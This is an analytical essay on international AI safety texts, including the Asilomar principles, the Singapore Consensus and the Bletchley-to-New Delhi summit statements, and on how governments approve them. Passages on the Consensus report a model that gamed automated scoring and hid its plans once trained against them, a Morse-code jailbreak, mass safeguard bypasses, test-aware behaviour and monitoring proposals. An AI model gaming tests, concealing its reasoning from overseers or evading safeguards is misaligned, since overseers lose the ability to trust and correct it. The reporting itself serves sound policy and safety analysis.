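Before the Future of Life Institute's conference on AI at Asilomar, California, in January 2017, the organisers condensed opinions from existing reports into a list of principles and asked attendees to comment on it. At the meeting, small groups rewrote the principles, sometimes producing rival versions. The organisers then surveyed all the attendees on each version and kept only the principles that at least 90% agreed with, as the institute explained in *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017). Attendees could choose to sign the resulting 23 principles, and other people could add their names later.

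Under this rule, it takes at least eleven opponents among 100 attendees to keep a principle out. At a summit, one determined government may be able to block a statement. The rule also prevents the organisers from deciding that a sentence they like has broad support when a fifth of the attendees dislike it. The Singapore Consensus gives no such figure, so readers have to trust the writers' judgement of what has broad support.

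The 90 per cent threshold favours principles that are hard to oppose. One of the 23, for example, is that superintelligence should be developed only in the service of widely shared ethical ideals and for the benefit of all humanity. People can agree with this while disagreeing about whether anyone should build superintelligence at all. The threshold also measures agreement only among the attendees, whom the organisers had invited.

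The Singapore organisers would have learned too little from a vote of this kind. Most specialists would probably say yes to each of several dozen research topics, because each is worth some effort. To learn participants' priorities, the organisers would have to make them choose, for example by asking how they would divide a fixed budget among the topics. They could then publish the average allocations and show where the answers differed most.

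### Agendas and open letters

An open letter usually makes a demand. A few people draft it, address it to a specific recipient and collect signatures, and most signatories have no chance to change the text. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies not to enforce agreements that stop staff from criticising them over risks, to set up an anonymous way to report concerns, and not to retaliate against people who go public.

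Six of the 13 people who signed the employees' letter did so anonymously. Anonymity would make little sense in a research agenda, which readers trust partly because they can check what its contributors know. The letter depended on its signatories' inside knowledge of the companies, and the people best placed to share that knowledge had the most to lose by giving their names. Bengio, Hinton and Russell endorsed the letter, and two of them helped to plan the Singapore meeting ten months later. The same scientists may sign a demand and contribute to an agenda, but readers should not assume that the agenda makes the same demand.

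| Text | Who wrote it | How a point got in | What a name means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore Consensus | Planning committee and writing coordinators, with comments from over 100 people | The writers judged that it had broad agreement | The person took part |
| IDAIS statements | A small group of scientists at a meeting of a few days | The signatories accepted one text | The person supports the whole text |
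| Asilomar principles | Organisers and attendees | At least 90% of attendees agreed | The person chose to be associated with the list |
| *A Right to Warn* | Current and former AI company employees | The signatories accepted one text | The person supports the demands, sometimes anonymously |

### Objections to choosing the experts

Critics can object that the organisers pick the people whose agreement they then announce. This is a serious problem for the Singapore Consensus, because five of the eight planners had already signed a statement on extreme risks, and the Future of Life Institute has taken a larger part in the second edition. The planners were always likely to conclude that loss of control over AI belonged on the list. Tegmark told AFP after the 2025 meeting that there was work "that everybody agrees should be done", but the document could not show that everybody agreed.

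Some selection is unavoidable, since most people who work on AI do not study its safety. The second edition's contributors also included people better known for work on the present harms of AI, such as Rumman Chowdhury of the non-profit Humane Intelligence. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace and colleagues, reports a survey of 2,778 researchers chosen because they had published at leading AI venues. About 70% thought that safety research should have a higher priority. The people who replied may have been unusually interested in the subject, and the survey does not show that they would choose the Singapore topics. But it does make it less likely that the apparent demand for safety research is only a result of whom the organisers invited.

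Singapore, the host, also had an interest in the agenda because it wants to be a centre for AI. Teo (2026), in *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange*, called safety "a vital aspect of our value proposition". The summary of the 2025 text, published by the Singapore Conference on AI, similarly says that a trusted ecosystem helps people to "embrace AI with confidence" and leaves the most room for innovation. Scientists working without a government might have given more space to the possibility that some systems should not be built.

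Such a meeting needs a host that both American and Chinese researchers can visit and work with, and Singapore is well placed to be one. Teo said in 2025 that Singapore had worked with the United States on aligning AI rules and had discussed AI safety with China. Scientists who rely on private money instead still depend on donors who have their own views about which risks matter.

A more practical worry is that companies involved in writing an agenda could steer it towards research that they already do or that makes their products easier to sell, and away from research that would support rules against them. Since 2025, the organisers have involved industry more closely, with a seat on the steering committee and a companion report that draws on developers' practices. However, the companies have the most advanced systems and know things about them that outsiders don't. The 2026 writers also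 included points that developers might not welcome. They wanted independent testers to have secure access to AI systems, and they wrote that market incentives had failed to prevent some incidents that researchers already knew how to avoid. Without the drafts, outsiders can't tell whether the companies tried to have other such points removed.

The objection that too few countries take part is harder to answer. Thirteen were present in 2026, while 90 have endorsed the New Delhi Declaration. Bengio and colleagues acknowledged that they wrote in English, that their contributors came from only some parts of the world, and that an estimated 6.8 billion people do not use generative AI. Teo asked the AI community to broaden participation.

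The number of countries behind a research agenda can affect its priorities, because people choose which problems to work on according to what they need. The number arguably matters less for a scientific question than for a political one, since a test that gives misleading results does so everywhere. Before the UN's Global Dialogue in July 2026, the organisers received over 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building (helping countries develop their own skills and resources) first, while most other groups put safety first, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. This supports the scientists' view that concern about safety goes well beyond their own circle, but it also suggests that an agenda backed by more governments would have had a different first item.

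The last objection is that the writers may have reached agreement by listing everything. A list of priorities can still leave a funder unsure what to pay for first if it isn't ranked. Teo said in May 2026 that there had been offers of funding for research projects prioritised through the Consensus, so the order matters more now than when the document was only a guide.

The writers limited the subject, and in the second edition they named three groups of priorities that the past year had made critical, covering misuse, models that anyone can download, and systems that resist oversight. But they also set out the most urgent research in seven policy areas, from cyberattacks to mental health, without ranking the areas. A funder who can afford only two of the seven has to choose them without the scientists' help.

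## What does each kind of text say about safety research?

The summit statements are much less detailed than the Singapore Consensus, so a funder who wants more help choosing projects than the Consensus gives won't find it there. The Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi statements are each between 750 and 1,100 words long, and the Seoul annex on safety science is about 420 words. The 2026 edition of the Consensus is about 50 pages long, excluding references. Governments gave safety research more space in the 2024 statements than in 2023, and almost none in 2025 and 2026.

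### Research in the summit statements

In the UK government's text of the Bletchley Declaration, the delegations resolved to support an "internationally inclusive network of scientific research on frontier AI safety" and to continue research on the subject. They used "resolve", their strongest verb, for both commitments. Their reason was that nobody fully understood what the most advanced models could do, so the risks were hard to predict. They called a deeper understanding of those risks "especially urgent".

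The countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023 agreed to support an international network of scientific research on frontier AI safety, but they didn't decide who would run it, who would pay for it or what it would study first. The network was meant to include existing collaborations between countries, so a government could count almost any joint research project it already had as part of it.

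The leaders who met in Seoul six months later used softer verbs. In the UK government's copy of the annex they "commend", "acknowledge the need", "express our shared intent" and "articulate our shared ambition". But they were much more definite about what they had in mind. They commended AI safety institutes for their research, testing and guidance, and they intended to use the International AI Safety Report to help align their policies. They then listed seven steps that they might take together:

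- make use of existing initiatives
- strengthen one another's capacity for research, testing and guidance
- share information about models, including their capabilities, limitations and risks
- monitor harms and safety incidents
- exchange tests and data sets, or create them jointly
- set up shared technical resources
- promote good security practices in research

An official at a safety institute could turn most of this list into a work plan. But the leaders introduced it with "may include", so no government had to take any particular step.

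In Paris, governments wrote very little about safety research. In the copy from the Prime Minister of Canada, they "commend" the two earlier summits and "note" the voluntary commitments made there. They promised only to "keep addressing" AI's risks to the integrity of information and to continue work on transparency.

The governments at the Paris summit encouraged research on AI's energy use and effects on jobs more than research on dangerous models. They welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use, to be run with the International Energy Agency, and recognised the need for a network of observatories to study AI's effects on jobs. They also reaffirmed their commitment to set up an international scientific panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly had agreed on in the Global Digital Compact.

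*88 Countries Adopt New Delhi Declaration On Trusted, Resilient & Efficient AI* (Bhavsar, 2026) reproduces the New Delhi declaration in full. The declaration's "Science" section is about using AI to do science, not research on making AI safe. In it, the governments "take note of" an International Network of AI for Science Institutions, which is meant to speed up the adoption of AI in research. The Bletchley governments had also wanted an international network of scientists, but to study the dangers of AI.

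Another section, "Secure and Trusted AI", comes closest to mentioning safety research. There the governments noted that it "remains important" to better understand "potential security aspects". They also recognised the Trusted AI Commons, a voluntary platform for sharing tools, benchmarks and good practice.

### The three areas of the Singapore Consensus

The scientists at the 2025 Singapore Conference on AI arranged their three research areas (assessment, building and control) roughly in the order developers encounter them.

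**Risk assessment** means estimating how severe and how likely a harm would be. Tests often measure the wrong thing. For example, tests of an AI system's values can give very different results because of simple choices in experimental design. The scientists therefore wanted more research on the science of measurement, so that two laboratories testing the same model would get the same result.

Secrecy is another problem, because a developer doesn't want outsiders to copy its model, and an outside tester doesn't want the developer to see the questions in advance and train the model to pass. The writers' ideal was a "double-blind" arrangement, in which the tester can't directly access the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and the developer can't find out exactly which tests were run. They thought this was possible, but that engineers still had to build it and decide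 how much access each kind of test requires.

**Building trustworthy systems** starts with stating what a system should do, which is harder than it sounds. In one case the writers described, developers gave a model programming tasks and scored its work automatically. The model looked for weaknesses in the scoring, wrote "let's hack", and passed the tests without solving the problems. When the developers trained it to stop making such plans, it learned to hide them. Research in this area includes finding loopholes in instructions before a model does and checking that a finished system does what its designers intended.

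The writers also wanted safeguards that people can't easily remove from open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. In 2025 they reported that a few dozen steps of further training on harmful data were often enough to undo the best available protections. A year later Bengio and colleagues reported that it took several hundred steps to undo the best methods of removing dangerous knowledge. The figures describe somewhat different techniques, so they are only a rough measure of progress, but they show that the problem was far from solved.

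**Control** after release relies partly on familiar methods, such as keeping logs or filtering a chatbot's answers before users see them. An off-switch is more complicated, because a system may be running in many places at once, and a system that is driving a car has to hand the task to something else before it stops.

The hardest problems in this area concern systems that might try to avoid human control. One proposal is to have weaker, trusted AI systems monitor stronger, untrusted ones. Another is to pair an agent with a second system that pursues no goals of its own. The second system would estimate the probability that the agent's next action breaks a safety rule, and block the action if that probability was too high.

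The 2026 edition added a fourth area, societal resilience, which includes screening orders for synthetic DNA so that someone who has obtained dangerous instructions from a model still can't easily get the materials. Most topics in that edition also begin with short notes on recent changes, the advantages of the approach and the remaining difficulties. A funder can use these notes to see whether a field lacks ideas, engineering or adoption.

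### Testing for dangerous capabilities in all five texts

A developer that has trained a new model may want to know whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. Testers first have to draw out any such ability, because a model may refuse a request that it could fulfil, or perform worse in a test than it would elsewhere. Then they have to judge how likely the model is to use the ability in practice. Finally, someone has to decide what level of ability is unacceptable.

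The Bletchley Declaration names biotechnology and cybersecurity as areas of special concern. It lists testing among developers' responsibilities and encourages them to be open about their plans to "measure, monitor and mitigate potentially harmful capabilities". It also puts metrics and tools for testing on the governments' own agenda. A public funder could cite the declaration to justify grants for tests in biology, and a company could respond by publishing its plans, but the declaration doesn't explain how to run a test or which results should stop a release.

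In the Seoul annex, the leaders wrote about how institutes could work together and did not mention biology, cyberattacks or any other specific danger. Two institutes could therefore cite it as a reason to build a test jointly and share what they found out about a model. It was less useful to a company or a university, because nearly all the steps were for governments and their institutes.

The two texts complement each other, since the Bletchley governments chose which dangers to address and the Seoul leaders described the cooperation. A funder who read both would have a reasonable outline of a programme on testing, but no method.

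**Paris.** The statement does not contain the words "testing" or "evaluation". The closest word is "audit", which appears in a list of projects that a new initiative on public-interest AI would support. A funder could pay for auditing tools under that heading and make them freely available. A company wanting to know what governments expected of it would have to consult the earlier commitments, which the governments in Paris noted but did not repeat.

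**New Delhi.** A laboratory could contribute a test to the Trusted AI Commons or adapt one from it, since the platform is meant to hold benchmarks. However, the governments didn't mention harmful capabilities. They recognised the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures", which leaves companies to decide what to test for. An open platform would also suit some tests better than others, because the Singapore Consensus warned in 2025 that methods for drawing out more dangerous abilities could be too sensitive to share.

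**Singapore.** In 2025 the scientists reported that existing tests could not rule out a harmful ability. They gave the example of a system that consistently explained how to build bombs if the user wrote in Morse code, which researchers discovered only after its release. The scientists wanted more reliable ways to draw out such abilities and efficient ways to infer that rare ones exist. They also recommended "uplift studies", which compare how well people do a task with and without a model's help. An uplift study could show whether a model helps a beginner in biology more than an ordinary internet search does, and a funder could commission one straight away.

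Bengio and colleagues went further in 2026, partly because testing had become harder. Participants in one large competition had found over 60,000 ways around the safeguards of 19 AI systems already in use. Apollo Research, a testing organisation, found that Anthropic's Claude 4.6 often wrote that it seemed to be in a test, and concluded that its test results were not reliable evidence of how the model would behave outside tests.

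The writers also explained that a good test result can mislead, because the worst behaviour testers find shows only that the model can be at least that bad. To get closer to the true limit, researchers have tested versions of a model without refusal training, given models extra tools, and made small changes to their internal workings. The writers wanted test reports to state the exact version of the system, its set-up, the method for drawing out its abilities, and the criteria for success. A laboratory could adopt all of this in its next round of tests without waiting for new research.

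None of the five texts answers the example's last question, how much ability is too much. Bengio and colleagues listed "developing practical thresholds" as a subject for further research. They could point to better ways of measuring danger, but a threshold also depends on how much danger people will accept.

### From "safety" to "security" and "trustworthy"

The summits' titles moved from "safety" to "action" and then "impact", and the words in the texts changed too. The counts below cover the body of each statement, excluding titles, headings and lists of signatories. Only whole words count, so "cybersecurity" and "trustworthiness" are left out.

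| Word | Bletchley, 2023 | Seoul annex, 2024 | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| safety | 12 | 14 | 4 | 0 |
| safe | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| security | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| secure | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| trustworthy | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| risk or risks | 18 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Approximate length in words | 1,100 | 420 | 750 | 800 |

The Seoul annex is about safety science, so its high count for "safety" is expected. The other three texts are general and easier to compare with one another, and their counts for the word fall from 12 to 4 to 0.

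The words "security" and "trustworthy" hardly became more common, although people often describe the change as a move from "safety" to these terms. "Security" went from one use in the Bletchley text, in the phrase "food security", to two in the New Delhi text, while "trustworthy" went from two uses to one. Most of the space that governments had given to safety went to other subjects, such as access to AI, skills and energy. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) similarly concludes that the spread and use of AI had become the main concern of the summit as a whole.

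Officials changed the wording in a few places. Governments wanted AI to be "safe, secure and trustworthy" at Seoul and in Paris, but "secure, trustworthy and robust" in New Delhi. At Bletchley in 2023, they described "deepening our understanding" of AI's potential risks as urgent, but in New Delhi in 2026 they used the phrase about potential security aspects and described the task as only important.

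The choice between "security" and "safety" can affect research. "Security" usually means protection against people who attack or misuse a system, while "safety" also covers accidents and systems that don't do what their makers intended. The Bletchley governments worried about "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", and the New Delhi governments wrote nothing similar. A funder who followed the New Delhi text closely could support work on hackers who steal models or trick them into misbehaving, but would have little reason to support work on a model that misleads its own developers.

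But a text's vocabulary doesn't always show what it covers. The 2025 Singapore Consensus explained "safe" as meaning "trustworthy, reliable, and secure", which makes the newer words part of safety, and both editions have "safety" in the title. Some government bodies have dropped "safety" from their names but still do testing. Britain's institute is now the AI Security Institute, and the American one is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which still convenes the international network of safety institutes, according to Brookings. South Korea and Japan have kept the older name. Brookings also found that people at the New Delhi summit still discussed safety, mostly as a practical matter of testing and standards, even though it had lost its place in the declaration.

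### Does negotiation make a text vague?

The Seoul annex contains more definite proposals on research than the Bletchley Declaration, in well under half the length. Officials negotiated both texts, which is evidence against the explanation critics often give, that summit statements are vague because every delegation can object to whatever it dislikes.

The size of the group may explain some of the difference. Eleven signatories supported the Seoul annex, compared with 29 at Bletchley, 60 on the Canadian list for Paris and 92 in New Delhi, and larger groups generally wrote less about safety research. But the 29 at Bletchley, who included China, "resolved" to support a research network, while the 11 in Seoul only had an "ambition" to develop one. Large groups could also be specific about other subjects. The New Delhi governments listed a charter, several platforms and two playbooks. The Paris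 governments were specific about electricity, naming the International Energy Agency as a partner, but not about testing, and size alone can't explain that difference.

The subject seems to matter more. The leaders in Seoul put their general views in the main declaration and kept the annex for scientific cooperation, which costs little and threatens few interests. Few governments would object to reproducible evidence, but rules for companies or limits on models are much more likely to divide them.

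Scientists also write more vaguely about some subjects than others, although none of them has a veto. The 2026 Singapore edition recommends "nuanced analysis, interdisciplinarity, and inclusion" both for studying AI's effects on society and for building systems that respect competing opinions. That advice would hardly help a funder choose between two proposals. The same edition is more specific about tampering with open-weight models, giving numbers and naming the techniques that failed, because researchers had run experiments. Scientists' vaguer passages tend to be about values, or about problems that nobody has managed to measure.

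Governments also find it easier to be definite about things that already exist. Some of the Seoul signatories had already set up safety institutes, and the first version of the International AI Safety Report was out. The French and Indian hosts filled their statements with projects that they or their partners had launched. If this is right, the annex is definite partly because officials were describing work under way, and the Paris text could have been just as definite about the institutes if governments had still wanted to mention them.

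A text can hedge often and still have substance. The phrases "as appropriate" and "where appropriate" appear five times in the Bletchley Declaration, three times in the much shorter Seoul annex, once in the New Delhi text and not at all in the Paris one. The Seoul annex has the most hedges for its length, and it is also the most definite of the four. Officials probably add such phrases when a sentence might otherwise oblige their government to do something, and the Paris text has few sentences on safety that would need softening.

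The critics are partly right about summits, since governments bargaining for a few weeks have less time to work out details than the Council of Europe had for its AI convention. Four statements are too few to separate the effects of group size, subject and time, especially as the summits also had different hosts. But the Seoul annex suggests that a small group of governments with similar institutions can write something useful about research even in a few weeks.

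### Does the agenda rank its problems?

According to the Singapore Conference on AI, a key goal of the 2025 meeting was "identifying and prioritising" research areas. The writers did much more identifying than prioritising. They ordered the topics by stage of development rather than importance. The only label that set some topics apart was "area of mutual interest", for work that rival companies or countries would gain from sharing, such as risk thresholds and records of serious incidents. That label helps a funder find work on which rivals might cooperate, but not decide which work is most urgent.

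In 2026 the writers identified some groups of priorities as critical but did not rank their seven policy areas. They also wrote that better tests for dangerous capabilities might be critical "on the timescale of several months". For sexual abuse images of children, they thought that the science was comparatively mature and that the main obstacles were getting common standards adopted and the lack of safeguards that people can't remove. A funder could infer that a new detection method would probably help less than getting companies to use the existing ones.

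Readers can also compare the two editions, although this is a less reliable guide. In the 2025 edition, off-switches, the science of measurement and corrigibility (designing systems that let authorised people correct them or shut them down) each had an entry. None has its own entry in the 2026 main report, although the ability to interrupt an AI agent is one of the ten principles in the companion report. The writers didn't explain the change, but they may have thought these topics less pressing or needed the space.

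The most useful guidance for a funder with a small budget may be a short passage at the end of the writers' notes on policy. In it they listed five kinds of work that matter in all seven areas:

- agreed thresholds for risk
- secure arrangements for outside testers
- better safety procedures inside companies
- shared reporting of incidents
- hardware that lets a company or government prove it is keeping a promise without revealing its secrets

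A funder who can't decide between cyberattacks and mental health could start with one of these, because it would be useful whichever danger turned out to be worse. Two of the five are also close to the Seoul leaders' goals of monitoring incidents and sharing resources for testing. An institute that chose either of those two could cite both the scientists and the eleven governments in support.

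## Who inside a government approves a signature?

An institute that cites the Seoul annex relies on a decision made inside each of the eleven governments. Most governments publish little about how they make such decisions. Ministries consult one another, a minister or leader agrees, and outsiders find out when the host publishes the list of supporters. The EU is an exception, because the European Commission has to ask the member governments in writing before it endorses anything at a summit.

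### The court case behind the EU's rules

The rules go back to a dispute over Swiss payments to new EU members. Switzerland is outside the EU but has access to much of its market, and in 2006 its government promised to ask the Swiss parliament for one billion francs for the ten countries that had joined in 2004. The Swiss said they could not conclude a binding agreement on this, so the two sides signed a memorandum of understanding. When Croatia was about to join, the member governments invited the Commission to discuss a similar payment, and the Swiss offered 45 million francs.

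Two commissioners signed the new text for the Union in November 2013, although the member governments had complained the month before that the Council had not approved it. The Council took the Commission to court, and ten governments intervened in support of the Council.

The Commission argued that the governments had already set the policy and that representing the Union abroad was its own job. It also pointed out that the Council objected only to the procedure, not to the outcome of the talks. In *Council v Commission* (2016), the Court of Justice of the EU rejected this. It held that the Council must assess whether signing a text serves the Union's interests, even if the text isn't binding. The Council can't do this in advance, because nobody knows what a text will contain until the talks are over. Permission to negotiate therefore doesn't include permission to sign. The Court annulled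 the Commission's decision but kept its effects in place until the Commission replaced it, to avoid damaging relations with Switzerland.

Two months later, in *Case before the Court of Justice of the European Union* (2016), the Council of the EU's lawyers explained the judgment to the member governments' ambassadors. The lawyers concluded that the Council must give explicit permission twice, once to open talks on a non-binding text and again to sign it, whether the text is bilateral or among many countries.

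The requirement for permission to sign has a stronger legal basis than the requirement for permission to negotiate. The governments had authorised the Swiss talks, so the judges did not have to decide what would have happened if they hadn't. The lawyers inferred the rule on opening talks from a passage that mentions such a decision only in passing, and they worked for the Council, which had just won the case. The Commission has nevertheless sought permission at both stages. According to the Council of the EU's *Follow up to Judgment in Case C-660/13* (2017), the most senior officials of the Council, the Commission and the EU's diplomatic service settled the administrative details in December 2017 so that the Council would receive texts in time to consider them. Council papers on the Seoul and Paris summits cite these arrangements.

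### Permission to negotiate and permission to endorse

The Commission first sends the Council a note naming the summit and stating that it intends to endorse a statement there. National officials examine the note in a working party, the ambassadors clear it, and ministers authorise the talks, usually without debate. They need not be technology ministers, because the Council is legally a single body. Employment and social affairs ministers authorised the talks on the Paris statement.

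When the final text is ready, the Commission asks for permission to endorse it. If time is short, the ambassadors can choose a written vote, in which each government emails a yes or a no by a deadline. A government that wants to put a comment on record has to send it with its answer.

The EU needs more approvals for a treaty than for a summit declaration. The Council of the EU's *Summary Record* (2026) lists both the New Delhi declaration and the International Coffee Agreement on the agenda of the ambassadors' meeting of 18 February 2026. The coffee agreement needed two Council decisions, one to sign it and one to conclude it, and the European Parliament's consent. The AI declaration needed only the Council's approval. National parliaments have no vote in the Council, but some can follow its papers. The Austrian Parliament, for instance, received the notice opening the Bletchley vote on the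 day it went out.

### The EU's approval of the four summit texts

The Council has followed the same two steps for each summit but has twice merged them.

| Summit | Permission to negotiate | Final text reached the governments | Permission to endorse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 1–2 November 2023 | Same vote as permission to endorse | By 27 October 2023 | 30 October 2023 |
| Seoul, 21–22 May 2024 | Same request as permission to endorse | 13 May 2024 | Due on 21 May 2024 |
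| Paris, 10–11 February 2025 | 2 December 2024 | 4 February 2025 | 6 February 2025 |
| New Delhi, text adopted 19 February 2026 | Ambassadors' clearance on 28 January 2026 | 13 February 2026 | Ambassadors chose a written vote on 18 February 2026 |

For Bletchley, the ambassadors agreed on a Friday to hold a written vote, and governments had until five o'clock on Monday to reply. The Council of the EU's *Written Procedure to approve the negotiations and endorse the communiqué* (2023) covered both steps in one question, so governments were authorising talks when they already had the result. All of them voted yes, according to the Council's *End of Written Procedure* (2023). Two days before the summit, Council officials were still calling the text a communiqué, although Britain published it as a declaration.

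The steps were combined again for Seoul because the organisers had told the Commission only at a late stage that they wanted governments to sign documents, according to the Council of the EU's *Information to the Council and request for endorsement* (2024). The Commission submitted its request on 8 May and showed drafts of all three texts to the working party the same day. On 13 May it submitted the final versions, revised after comments from national officials. The ministers were due to approve them on 21 May, the day the summit opened.

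Because the wording might still change, Council officials proposed letting the Commission accept late adjustments, "provided that the changes do not affect the substance and intent" of the EU's positions. This was practical, but it fits awkwardly with the 2016 judgment, in which the judges wanted the Council to check a text's actual content before anyone signed it. Under the Seoul arrangement, the Commission's negotiators would have been the first to judge whether a change was substantive.

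The EU had much more time before Paris. The Commission announced its intentions on 19 November 2024, and the ministers gave permission to negotiate ten weeks before the summit, which left time for the working party to discuss drafts three times in January. But the Council of the European Union approved the final text in a rush. It opened the vote on 5 February with a deadline of noon the next day, extended the deadline twice, and closed the vote at 19.09 on 6 February with every government in favour. The notice of the result doesn't explain the extensions.

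Italy voted yes and attached a statement, which the Council of the EU's *End of Written Procedure* (2025) reproduces in full. The Paris text announced a platform and incubator for AI in the public interest. In its statement, Italy reserved the right to decide later whether it was interested in joining, because "there are not enough details about it available to date". The Council arranged to enter the statement in its minutes.

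Italy could therefore record its doubt without delaying the other 26 governments or asking France to change the text. It probably worried that someone would later treat its vote as a promise to take part or to pay. The reservation doesn't appear in the Paris statement, which Italy also signed in its own name.

The Paris papers also show a weakness in the procedure. The governments voted on the words of one numbered document, and the request to the ambassadors contained no allowance for later changes like the one proposed for Seoul. The sentence on AI governance was different in the published statement, but no government seems to have complained, perhaps because national officials had probably seen that wording in an earlier draft.

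The Commission gave notice on 15 January 2026 that it intended to enter into discussions for New Delhi, according to a register entry for the Council of the EU's *Commission's intention to enter into discussions* (2026). The Council's *Summary Record* (2026) shows that the ambassadors cleared the request on 28 January without discussing it. Such requests were routine by then. The previous item on the list was a joint statement with Singapore on digital cooperation, and in February the ambassadors also cleared talks on a roadmap with Latin America and a declaration about water in the Mediterranean.

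The Council of the European Union sent the EU governments the text on 13 February, marked as the "2nd step" of the procedure. In 2016 the Council's lawyers had written that any meaningful decision to open talks must specify the other parties. Nobody can do that while a summit's host is still looking for supporters, so the governments had to decide without knowing who else would be on the list.

The ambassadors chose a written vote only one day before the date on the declaration. The Council does not seem to have published the result, but the Commission would have broken the 2016 ruling if it had endorsed the text without the Council's approval. On 20 February the Commission announced that Henna Virkkunen, its executive vice-president for technology, would endorse the declaration for the EU (European Commission, *European Union endorses Leaders' Declaration at AI Summit in India*, 2026).

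Every government voted yes in both votes with a published result, Bletchley and Paris. That doesn't prove that the vote is a formality, because a government with a serious objection can raise it in the working party, when the Commission can still ask the host for a change. Voting no a few days before a summit would mean trying to keep the EU out of a text that many of its members were about to sign themselves.

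The procedure probably has more effect on the timetable. A host that wants the EU to sign has to finish the text early enough for 27 governments to vote on it, which may be one reason India's declaration hardly changed after 10 February.

The Council's decision covers only the EU as a whole, and each member government decides separately whether to add its own name. Of the 27 member states, only France, Germany and Italy did so on the two Seoul leaders' texts, though the other 24 could influence the EU's position in Brussels. Ireland is not listed on the Seoul ministers' statement, but it had a say in whether the EU supported it.

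### The United States and Britain

An American president doesn't need anyone's vote to endorse a non-binding statement. Even binding agreements rarely go to the Senate, which has to approve treaties by a two-thirds majority. Bradley (2024), in *Amendments to the Case-Zablocki Act Concerning Reporting and Publication of International Agreements*, cites a State Department count of 702 treaties and 11,698 other binding agreements between 1939 and 1989. Congress has mostly accepted this, but the Case-Zablocki Act of 1972 requires the executive to report to Congress the agreements that do not go through the Senate.

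Officials long held that the Act did not apply to non-binding texts. In 2020, Bradley, a law professor at the University of Chicago, and two colleagues called this a potentially large loophole. Congress partly closed it in December 2022. Each month, the secretary of state must now send congressional leaders and committees the text of every "qualifying non-binding instrument" and the legal authority for it, and must publish these texts at least every 120 days. A text qualifies if it "could reasonably be expected to have a significant impact" on American foreign policy, or if the chair or senior minority member of one of the foreign affairs committees asks for it in writing. Texts concluded by the armed forces or intelligence agencies under their own authorities are exempt.

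Unlike the Council, Congress gets involved only after the decision. An agency must send a text to the State Department within 15 days after it is final. The Act requires an agency to consult the secretary of state before signing only if the agreement is binding.

The new duty took effect in September 2023. In early October, a month before Bletchley, the State Department (2023) issued criteria for identifying the texts the duty covers. Every AI summit text the United States has supported therefore came after the change in the law. It is unclear whether the department counted any of them as covered, and there appears to be no public confirmation that it reported one to Congress.

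The criterion could support either answer. Officials could argue that a statement asking so little of governments is unlikely to have a significant impact. But in the Seoul annex, the leaders discussed sharing information about the capabilities and risks of AI models, which is easier to call significant because many of the most advanced models are American. A committee leader could settle the question by asking for the text.

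Even if the department reported nothing, that would not prove it thought the texts unimportant. Bradley and his colleagues studied reports on binding agreements from 1989 to 2017 and found many late or missing. The Act also does not cover refusals to sign, so Congress had no right under it to an explanation when the United States stayed out of the Paris statement.

British ministers face even fewer formal requirements. Under the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010, the government normally has to lay a treaty before Parliament for 21 sitting days before ratifying it. But the Act covers only agreements binding under international law, so ministers can endorse a summit statement without showing it to Parliament first. The Foreign Office's guidance on such texts deals largely with drafting, such as using "will" instead of "shall" so that nobody mistakes the text for a treaty.

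Some parliamentarians object to this freedom. In 2022 a House of Lords committee criticised the government for putting its plan to send asylum seekers to Rwanda in a memorandum of understanding, which Parliament had no formal chance to scrutinise. An AI summit statement affects individuals far less directly, so it is much less likely to cause such a dispute.

A British or American leader can decide on the morning of a summit whether to support a statement, but the European Commission can't. Once the member governments have all voted yes, the Commission would find it hard to explain not supporting it.

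### Scientists and officials who write as individuals

A university professor who contributes to a research agenda usually doesn't need permission. Researchers at companies may have to ask their employers, who often review what staff publish. If an employer refuses, the other contributors publish the document without that researcher.

The European Commission would have had to ask the member governments before putting the EU's name on the 2025 Singapore Consensus, but staff of its AI Office could contribute under their own names.

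Under the EU's Staff Regulations, officials who want to publish something about the Union's work must tell their institution in advance. The institution has 30 working days to object, and can do so only if the publication could seriously harm the Union's interests. If it doesn't object in that time, the official can publish, much as under a silence procedure.

It is not public whether the AI Office staff gave such notice before the Singapore conference, or thought they needed to. The British, Japanese and Korean safety institutes do not seem to have published how they cleared their employees' contributions either.

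The note that contributors' views may differ from their employers' is least convincing for Singapore's own officials. They probably contributed as part of their jobs, since their agency organised the conference. In their case, the note mainly protects the government, which can promote the Consensus abroad without having adopted every recommendation in it.

US ethics rules generally allow federal staff to write in a private capacity if they make clear that they are not speaking for their agency, so the rules alone don't explain why no federal staff were among the 2025 contributors. The organisers may not have invited any, or those invited may have declined.

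## Why have some governments refused to sign?

British and American leaders can endorse or refuse a summit statement without a vote. In February 2025 both governments declined to endorse the Paris statement, which about 60 other governments and organisations supported. A year later both endorsed the New Delhi declaration. China sent officials to the ministers' meeting in Seoul in May 2024 but is not listed on the statement adopted there. Governments seldom give detailed reasons for these choices, so most explanations rest partly on inference.

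### Seoul: China in the room but not on the list

China did not sign the ministers' statement at Seoul, the only one of the summit's three texts it could have refused. The hosts used the same invitation list as at Bletchley but invited China only to the ministers' meeting, according to CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit*.

China's attendance at the Seoul summit is well documented. *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, Nishida Shoji’s participation* (2024), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, lists 19 governments, including China, as the main participants in the ministers' sessions. All of them except China also appear on its list of governments that adopted the statement. MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024), published on the day of the meeting, also reported that China was present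 but not part of the agreements.

According to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *South Korea’s Tech Prowess Takes Centre Stage at AI Seoul Summit*, Chinese representatives signed both ministerial and business statements. The ministerial statement does not name China, so the claim that they signed it is probably a mistake. The confusion may come from the company pledges made at the same event, where Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer, was one of 16 companies that promised to publish how they would measure severe risks and keep them within limits.

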